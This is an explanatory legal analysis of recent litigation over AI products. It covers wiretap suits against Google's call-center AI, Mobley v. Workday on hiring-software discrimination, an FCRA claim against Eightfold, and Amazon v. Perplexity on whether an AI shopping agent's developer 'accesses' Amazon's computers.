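The capability test mattered more in *Ambriz v. Google*. Google sells businesses an AI system that answers customer calls, transcribes them and suggests replies to human staff. Misael Ambriz sued over a call to Verizon. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint because the law exempts phone companies and their agents, according to *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*. An amended complaint survived a motion to dismiss in February 2025. According to Weil's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (2026), Google's terms allowed it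 to use the data for its own purposes if its business customers agreed, and the judge inferred from this that Google was technically able to do so.

Both rulings came before any evidence was presented, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A suit over the shoe company Converse's website chat got past that stage, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse in 2025 because nothing showed that its chat supplier had read the plaintiff's messages in transit (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*). This defense is harder to make for an AI voice assistant, which has to process a caller's words during the call to answer them.

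Plaintiffs are now suing over other products that listen to conversations. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe claims over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. Ruehr, in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, mentions a complaint alleging that a bot from the company Granola joined video calls without participants' knowledge.

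### Where the old words stopped stretching

| Law | Original target | New use | Damages per violation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | Mass telemarketing calls and faxes | Bulk texts, AI voices | $500 to $1,500 | Autodialer ban narrow; FCC reading covers AI voices but does not bind judges |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Video rental records | Tracking pixels on sites with video | $2,500 | Supreme Court decision pending |
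| California Invasion of Privacy Act (1967) | Phone tapping | Website trackers, AI that handles calls | $5,000 | AI call claims survive early motions; judges divided over websites |
| Title III (1990) | Physical access to businesses | Websites | None under federal law | Covers sites tied to premises; courts split on online-only firms |

The general words "artificial", "similar", "in any other manner" and "other service establishment" gave judges room to apply the four laws to something new. Technical conditions were harder to extend. Duguid lost because of the phrase about random number generators, and many website claims under the California law (CIPA) have failed because of the phrase "in transit". In one of them, Judge Charles Breyer refused to include a company's later attempt to read a message. Crowell & Moring's *Appellate Guidance Needed on California Chatbot Litigation* quotes him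 as writing that this "would stretch CIPA's statutory language too far".

Federal courts have further stretched California's ban on pen registers, devices that log the numbers dialed from a phone. A judge found in January 2026 that every federal court to decide the question had rejected the argument that the ban excludes website trackers, according to *Interlocutory Review Denied Following Ruling On Website Tracker As Pen Register* (Mealey's, 2026).

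Criminal penalties, by contrast, tend to make judges read a law more narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor, and they give the words the same meaning in a civil suit. Massachusetts' highest court applied this rule in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024) and held that the state's 1968 wiretap law did not clearly cover tracking people who browse hospital websites. Judge Vince Chhabria also read California's wiretap law, CIPA, narrowly in a pixel case against an eating-disorder clinic, and he urged the legislature to "bring CIPA into the modern age", according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground*. Title III of the ADA has no criminal penalties, which may partly explain why judges have read it more broadly.

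Criminal penalties do not determine the outcome of every case, though, since the judges in *Taylor* and *Ambriz* also applied a criminal law. A machine that listens to a phone call is close to what California legislators feared in 1967, closer than a pixel that reports page views.

The California law applies to any person, so Taylor could sue the AI company directly, whereas Title III suits rarely reach the maker of a shop's software.

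### What a fixed price per violation changes

Title III encourages lawyers to file many small suits, while fixed damages encourage them to combine many people's claims in one suit. If 10,000 Californians call restaurants served by one AI company, and each call is a violation, damages at $5,000 per call would total $50 million. Twenty callers would be enough to reach $100,000, the top of the range that Bagenstos thought would attract lawyers who work for a share of the winnings.

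The dispute over online faxes in *McLaughlin* mattered so much because of the same arithmetic. Twelve people with one fax each could claim a total of $6,000 at the basic rate, which would not pay for a week of a lawyer's time in federal court.

Small businesses face these larger claims too, and a demand letter is more frightening when the law sets damages for each visitor. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Mark, represents small firms threatened with suits under the video law because they have videos on their websites. The Retail Litigation Center's brief in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) calls class actions over ordinary shopping videos abusive.

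Standing limits these suits in federal court, as it does in website accessibility cases. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), where the Ninth Circuit held that routine website tracking had caused the plaintiff no real harm. In July 2026 a federal judge in California relied on *Popa* to refuse a class action, because the court would have had to examine each member's injury separately (Mayer Brown, *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification*, 2026). Four days later a state appeals court found a class action appropriate in a suit over tracking pixels on a hospital group's websites (Horvitz & Levy, *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software*, 2026). Plaintiffs thus have a reason to prefer state court, as they do in New York's accessibility cases.

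Legislators have started to respond to the volume of claims. In September 2026 California's legislature sent the governor a bill to bar private suits under a key provision of the wiretap law over website tracking, according to Law360's *Calif. Passes Bills To Limit Tracking Suits, Boost Privacy*. The bill concerns websites, so claims over AI that answers the phone would presumably still be allowed.

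Companies can easily avoid most of this liability by asking for consent. Kagan compared it to the cookie boxes that people click a thousand times a day. An AI company could play a one-sentence notice at the start of each call, and Weil advises companies to disclose the AI and get agreement before they collect anything. Title III has no equivalent, since a shop cannot escape its duty by asking blind customers to accept a broken checkout. A consent notice gives callers useful information, but it does not make the AI take the order correctly or charge the right amount.

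Under the capability test, a supplier also has a good defense if it builds its system so that it cannot reuse callers' conversations, and this design gives callers real privacy. Weil recommends it where feasible but expects it to be harder for companies that need the data for their own purposes, such as training their models. For those companies, the recorded notice will usually be cheaper.

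## Mobley v. Workday: employment discrimination law and automated hiring

Unlike California's wiretap law, federal employment discrimination law mainly binds employers and employment agencies. It seems not to cover a company that only sells hiring software to employers, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of whether it does. The case has survived mainly because Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

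### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and was rejected every time. One of the companies was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. Another rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out these allegations. Judge Rita Lin, who also ruled in the case about Google's call-center AI, had to take them as true when she decided the motion.

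In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers that had rejected him. Suing Workday let him use all of his rejections, while a claim against any one employer would have rested on only one. He alleged race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, age discrimination under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, and disability discrimination under the employment provisions of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

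Judge Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). She objected that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (quoted in Proskauer 2024).

Mobley had argued that Workday was an employment agency because it controlled access to jobs. The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". In July 2024 Lin rejected this theory for good. She reasoned that procuring employees means finding them, and Mobley had found the openings himself on sites such as LinkedIn before he saw Workday's software. The ruling may fit the company's newer products less well. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose Fetch feature suggests past applicants to recruiters for open jobs. That looks more like finding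 employees, but a different plaintiff would have to make that argument.

### The words "any agent"

Mobley's other theory succeeded in the same order. Title VII defines an employer as a business with at least fifteen employees and "any agent" of that business, and the age and disability laws have similar definitions. Lin reasoned that because "employer" includes the employer's legal agents, the ban on refusing to hire someone because of race applies to those agents too.

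She then had to decide which outsiders count. Using a test from a 1984 Eleventh Circuit decision, she considered whether the employer had handed over functions that employers traditionally perform. Other appeals courts had reasoned similarly, including the First Circuit in *Carparts*, the AIDS benefits case that plaintiffs now cite against websites. In 1982 the Second Circuit held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women.

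Choosing whom to interview is such a function, and Mobley's complaint quoted Workday's website, which described "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Lin thought it made no difference that software did the sorting, because the earlier courts had asked what the employer delegated, not how the outsider did the work. Otherwise the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that paid women less.

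The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a company, so the theory avoids the usual obstacle to applying agency law to AI, which is that software is not a person and cannot consent. Title III has no "any agent" clause, which helps explain why website plaintiffs rarely hold a supplier liable.

### Workday's answer from an older case

In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age law. Workday took this to mean that the words "any agent" only make employers liable for what their legal agents do, and do not make the legal agents themselves liable.

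Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. The *Miller* court had reasoned that Congress exempted small firms and so could not have meant to expose individual employees, and that an employer facing liability would stop its supervisors from discriminating. Neither reason fits a large software company whose customers do not closely control its tools. Lin gave the example of a supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject every graduate of a historically Black college. The employers would not be discriminating intentionally because they would not know, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier was.

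Lin's example is persuasive about the law's purpose, but the text supports her reading less well. The *Miller* court described the "any agent" clause as a way to make employers liable for what their employees do. On Lin's reading, the same two words make a supplier directly liable but not a supervisor. The Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on that reading.

### Control over a tool the employer cannot see into

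Title VII leaves "agent" undefined, and Lin cited no common-law definition of a legal agent. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), a dispute over who counted as an "employee" under pension law, the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning unless the statute indicates otherwise. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) uses the Restatement's definition of "agent", which requires the principal's assent, action on the principal's behalf, the principal's control, and the legal agent's consent.

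Three of these are easy to find. An employer assents by signing the contract, the screening serves the employer's hiring, and Workday consents by doing the work. Control is harder to establish, because employers cannot inspect the scoring rules or supervise them as they run.

Chang answers that the Restatement requires only a right to control, even if the principal rarely uses it. It also treats professionals as legal agents even though the principal cannot direct their professional judgment, such as how a lawyer weighs a precedent. Employers can switch off Workday's features, reconfigure them, audit the results, override a score or end the contract, and Chang thinks that is enough. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the principal keeps formal control but the supplier's tool makes the decisions.

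Some of these powers are weak evidence of control. Any customer can cancel a contract with a supplier, for example. The power to override a score is better evidence, if recruiters see the score and have time to question it.

Lin's answer to *Miller* is also in tension with the Restatement, which makes control a condition of legal agency. She distinguished Workday from a supervisor partly because its customers did not tightly control its tools. The two positions can be reconciled if employers have a right of control that they seldom use, but this leaves the plaintiffs a fairly narrow set of facts to prove. Workday has a similar problem. It told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" to show that it decides nothing, but that statement also helps the plaintiffs with the hardest part of the Restatement's test.

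### Deciding or supplying a tool

Lin did not treat every software company as an employer. She distinguished Workday because its tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision, and neither does the email service that carries the rejection.

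Chang turns this into a scale of how much weight the supplier's output carries in the decision. The scale runs from a searchable database of candidates, which carries no weight, to an automatic rejection, which decides the outcome. Recommendations that a recruiter reviews fall in between. Chang would treat the supplier as a legal agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendations, but not if they use them as one input among several. A company that publishes an AI model for employers to run themselves is outside the scale, since no employer has delegated anything to it. So when an employer screens applicants with an AI agent, this theory would probably cover the company that sells the hiring product but not the developer of an openly published model that the product uses.

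Lin applied a broader test when she let the age claim go forward as a group case in May 2025. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she held that whether the recommendations were biased was a question common to the group, regardless of how much weight particular employers gave them. Chang's narrower test fits the word "delegate" better. It would also help Workday, because recruiters at thousands of companies surely follow the scores to different degrees, so Workday would be a legal agent for some customers and not for others.

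### How unequal effects become a claim

Mobley first accused Workday of intentional discrimination. Judge Lin dismissed those claims because Mobley argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, which does not show intent. His remaining claims allege disparate impact, which plaintiffs show through a neutral practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent.

Suppose a warehouse company's screening tool passes 100 of 200 white applicants (50 percent) and 30 of 100 Black applicants (30 percent). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Here the Black applicants' rate is 60 percent of the white applicants' rate (30 divided by 50), which counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have needed to pass 40 Black applicants to meet the 80 percent threshold.

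The ratio is only a first check. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, chance could easily explain the gap. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age, so Mobley's age claim will depend more on statistical tests like this.

Even if a plaintiff proves a gap, an employer can still win under Title VII by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Under the age law, employers need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

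A small company may never see enough applicants for a meaningful test, but its software supplier does, which makes the supplier an attractive defendant. Combining data from different employers can mislead, though. Suppose one employer interviews 60 percent of its applicants and another interviews 20 percent, regardless of age. If 80 of 100 younger applicants choose the first employer and 80 of 100 older ones choose the second, the combined interview rates are 52 percent for younger applicants and 28 percent for older ones. The tool would fail the four-fifths check even though it treated both age groups alike. Experts can correct for this by comparing applicants within each employer, if they can get the data.

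Workday also objected that its features affect applicants differently at different companies. Lin answered that nearly every large disparate impact case has such variation, and that plaintiffs can still prove a net effect with statistics. She also held that applicants can be part of the group without showing they were qualified, although their qualifications may affect who can collect damages.

### From 1.1 billion applications to 15,000 people

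Lin's May 2025 order created a collective, a group case under the age law that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out which grades from Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature ("strong", "good", "fair" or "low") count as a recommendation.

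Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Chang and others cite the figure as the size of the case, but it counts applications rather than people, and Mobley alone accounts for more than 100. Lin thought the figure was a rough estimate that ignored the limits on the collective. She added that a large number of alleged victims was no reason to keep them from hearing about the case.

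In July 2025 the judge added applicants whom HiredScore's features had assessed to the collective. The court then authorized notices to potential members, who had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people joined, a large group for an employment case but a tiny fraction of those eligible.

### The 2026 rulings

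Workday next argued that job applicants cannot sue for disparate impact under the age law, because the relevant clause protects only people who already have the job. This argument could have ended the age claim, and the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have agreed with it. Workday added that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. It also argued that a 2017 California ruling in favor of applicants was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, because it had relied on *Chevron* deference to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws.

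On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected all of Workday's arguments (HR Dive, 2026). She wrote that the 2017 judge had not relied on deference, and that *Loper Bright* still lets courts give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, as she did the EEOC's long-standing view. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments sketchy and suspects that the company wants to delay. That criticism seems unfair on the age question, since two full appeals courts accept Workday's position. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately because an appeal would not end the case sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The age collective therefore rests on a reading of the law that the Ninth Circuit may eventually reject.

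Chang is right that *Loper Bright* leaves Lin's reasoning for the legal-agent theory intact, because Lin relied on the wording of the statutes and earlier court decisions and deferred to no agency. For the same reason, the theory keeps its legal basis even though the EEOC, which supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, later withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. However, an appeals court that interprets the statutes for itself may read "any agent" as Workday does.

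The March ruling dismissed the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the complaint did not connect them to the state. The plaintiffs, who by then included people claiming sex discrimination, tried again, alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. On June 22, 2026, Lin let these claims proceed, even for applicants who live outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers'. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a legal agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring.

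This may be the plaintiffs' most secure ground, because it doesn't depend on *Miller*. California's civil rights regulators have also adopted rules that define a legal agent in similar terms, including when an automated system does the work. Chang counts the regulators, Judge Lin and the plaintiffs' lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same view. That overstates their independence, since the lawyers had good reason to copy the judge's wording.

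The June order also revived a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleged that the tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin removed a new claim about bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools on its own applicants. Both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make.

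### What nobody has proved

All of these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is Workday an employment agency? | No, on the facts alleged |
| Can a software supplier be an employer's legal agent? | Yes, in Lin's court, if employers delegated hiring functions to it |
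| Did employers delegate those functions to Workday? | Alleged, not proved |
| Did Workday discriminate on purpose? | Claim dismissed; new evidence could revive it |
| Can applicants bring disparate impact claims over age? | Yes, in Lin's court; two appeals courts disagree |
| Do the tools disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Alleged, not proved |
| Can the plaintiffs continue as a group? | Workday is contesting it |

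*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that even the 1:50 a.m. rejection may have come from software merely applying a minimum requirement the employer had chosen. Lin's own spreadsheet example would then protect Workday.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. It also opposed a request to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, whose members would be included without having to join. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's claim that these classes would take in "millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the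 people who joined the collective. This is the first stage at which Lin will weigh evidence on whether the plaintiffs have enough in common. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that she will hear the request to break up the collective on March 9, 2027.

### Why the suits continue without the government

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact liability. The EEOC took down its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. In April, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the order covered the EEOC and the Justice Department. In December, the Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rules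 for organizations that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute or bind a private plaintiff. Since 1991 Title VII has set out how to prove disparate impact, and people can sue under it without the government's support. The government's retreat still deprives plaintiffs of an ally that can investigate, and it leaves enforcement to private lawyers, as in website accessibility. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, has defended disparate impact theory in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

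The age claim is the most vulnerable if courts follow the government's lead, because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, unlike Title VII, has no clause that spells out disparate impact. Plaintiffs rely on how courts have read its more general wording.

### The credit-report route

In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, in a California state court. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, but the applicants did not claim discrimination. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. The complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* alleges that the company collected personal information about candidates from unverified outside sources and used it to rank them by their "likelihood of success", without their knowledge or consent.

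Congress wrote the Fair Credit Reporting Act to give people some protection against secret files. It covers businesses that assemble or evaluate information about consumers for others to use, including in hiring. An employer must tell the applicant and get permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy. The company that compiles the report must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and must investigate disputes.

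Plaintiffs can win this kind of claim without showing that a tool is biased or that Eightfold is anyone's legal agent. A willful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so the total for a large class can be substantial even if nobody can show lost wages. Chang thinks the plaintiffs also chose this law because Eightfold ranks candidates for a recruiter to review and does not reject them by itself.

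Eightfold's best defense is probably that it supplies software for evaluating an employer's own applicants and does not compile reports. The allegation about outside sources matters because a tool that reads only the résumé an applicant submitted looks much less like a credit bureau.

This route would give suppliers different incentives from Mobley's. A supplier could comply by asking permission, showing people their reports and correcting mistakes, while still using a scoring method that disadvantages older applicants. But applicants who can see their reports may discover that the software misread a job title, which nobody in Mobley's position can check.

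### What suppliers have reason to change

Disparate impact gives a supplier a reason to test its tools and remove features that stand in for age, race or illness, such as graduation year or a gap in employment. In one respect this is a better incentive than website law provides, because the rate at which a group's applicants pass a hiring screen is close to a measure of the harm, whereas a page can pass an accessibility scan while a blind customer still cannot check out. Title VII also forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex, so a supplier cannot easily raise one group's pass rate by adding points and has to change what the tool looks for.

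Testing also produces evidence, which the court has made easy to withhold. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports her reasons, which were that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday did not waive this protection by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

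Companies are likely to respond by running bias tests through their lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise. That is better than no testing, and a company might never test if it expected to have to give the results to the other side in a lawsuit. But a company that shares its results freely with its engineers, its customers or a regulator now risks losing the protection. Applicants can find out that Workday tests for bias but not what the tests found.

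Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which the plaintiffs need to calculate pass rates. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the customer owns that data under the standard contract. The contract allows Workday to disclose the data under a court order, and Lin had earlier expected that exception to help the plaintiffs reach potential members of the collective. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday enough control over the data. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Leaving the data with customers and the tool with Workday protects applicants' privacy but makes bias harder to detect from outside.

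Records showing that a company knew of bias are the riskiest to keep. Beeler ordered Workday to produce demographic reports on its workforce because it uses the same tools in its hiring, and the reports bear on what it knew. Lin has said that the plaintiffs may seek to restore their claims of intentional discrimination if they find evidence of intent. Bussing observes that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems" but still advises employers to audit their results and fix what they find. That advice is sensible for a company prepared to make changes, but a company that isn't has a legal reason not to audit.

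Some of the easiest responses to Mobley would not change who gets an interview. Lin inferred automation partly from rejections sent in the middle of the night, so a supplier could hold its rejection emails until morning. It could also delete words like "automatically" from its website, move its scoring rules into settings that each employer formally chooses, or require a recruiter to click "approve" on every rejection. Under Chang's test, requiring approval would not help if recruiters approved nearly everything, but proving that they did would take a log of how often they disagreed with the software. A supplier worried about Mobley's theory might prefer not to keep that log, and without it an employer cannot tell whether its recruiters are reviewing anything.

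## Amazon v. Perplexity: computer access law and a shopping agent

Derek Mobley could sue a software supplier because the hiring statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of the employer. The main federal law against hacking has no such wording. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably does not cover the developer of an AI agent that shops on Amazon against Amazon's wishes.

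### How Comet shops for a user

Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers.

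The court thought the clearest description of this system came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief with Mozilla and others. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges found the description consistent with both companies' accounts.

Before Comet came out, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) puts that choice at the center of the dispute, since such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. Perplexity replied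 that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*.

### The hacking law and the March injunction

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. It is a criminal law, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue. Amazon sued under a clause that covers "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

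Customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts but Amazon had not, so Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco had to decide whose permission counted. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a social media site whose users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts, and it kept accessing those accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

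On March 9, 2026, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, though she considered it a close question. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

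### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. At the argument in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a comparison less favorable to Perplexity, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as quoted by Stockopedia.

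The court vacated the injunction on August 4 without choosing between the analogies. Judge Milan Smith's opinion began with the meaning of "accesses". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who ran a license plate search for money, the Supreme Court read "access" to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's system directly.

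Smith then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which he took to mean a person. He quoted a definition from federal criminal law that includes companies as well as individuals. He reasoned that the Assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing the computers. Smith concluded that the user accesses them with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

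The rule of lenity, which Massachusetts' highest court had applied to the state's wiretap law, supported the same result, even though Amazon had brought a civil suit. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make its own customers criminals for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it. They also thought the reading strayed far from the law's purpose of stopping people from breaking into computers.

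The Ninth Circuit explained that in its earlier *Power Ventures* ruling, it had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether Power had permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. The company said the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price, but the judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk, and thought that an injunction would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without need.

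The opinion is narrow. The court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could "avoid liability for the Assistant's actions" under other bodies of law, including tort. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as entering a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges were reviewing a preliminary order on a limited record and did not reach the questions of authorization or loss. A user whose Assistant bought the wrong boots could therefore still sue Perplexity for negligence, though Perplexity would surely quote the passage saying that the user was the one who acted.

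### Whose tool is the Assistant?

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. The outcome seems right, but some of the reasoning is weaker than the opinion suggests.

Calling the Assistant a tool settles very little, because the court still had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was using it. Amazon had sued a company, which counts as "whoever" under the definition the court quoted, and people commonly break into computers by using software.

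The absence of a direct connection does not settle that either. A hacker who enters a bank's computer through a stranger's laptop never connects to the bank directly, but it is still the hacker who breaks in, not the laptop's owner. Comet's users, unlike that owner, choose the software and ask for the result. The user's direction is therefore a better reason for the holding than the route the data takes, which is at most evidence of that direction.

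California's computer access law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed", and Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for moving through Amazon's site. The court accepted that the state law might define access more broadly, but held that the user was still the person causing it. It did not fully explain why two parties could not both cause the same access.

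Lenity is a stronger ground, because Amazon's reading would give every website great power over its visitors' software. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, observes that any platform could expose an agent's developer to federal liability simply by objecting to the agent. The same reasoning could apply to browser extensions, password managers and accessibility tools. A shop whose site doesn't work with screen readers could then threaten the makers of software that helps blind customers use the site. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation, sees the ruling as a win for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

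Wu adds that Amazon has an agent of its own, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

### Ticket bots and remote video recorders

Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks in added comments how much a developer can do before it becomes the actor. He compares the Perplexity case with two older ones. In one, *Cablevision*, a company let customers record television programs on its equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button.

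In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that bought tickets quickly. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should now beat Perplexity on other grounds.

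The direct-connection test could reconcile the results, since RMG's addresses contacted Ticketmaster while Comet's requests come from the user's computer. But the brokers controlled their purchases at least as much as Comet's users do. A rule that depends on routing would treat similar conduct differently, and a developer could change the outcome by redesigning its network. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what developers do for their users. He thinks this could make the cases consistent in principle, but with unpredictable results and high defense costs.

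### A more independent agent

In its petition for a rehearing before eleven judges, Amazon argued that Perplexity controls what its shopping agent does. A customer may say only "order paper towels", Amazon argued, and Perplexity's software then decides to enter Amazon's site, presents the customer's stored login and clicks through secured pages. In such a case, Amazon wrote, "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*).

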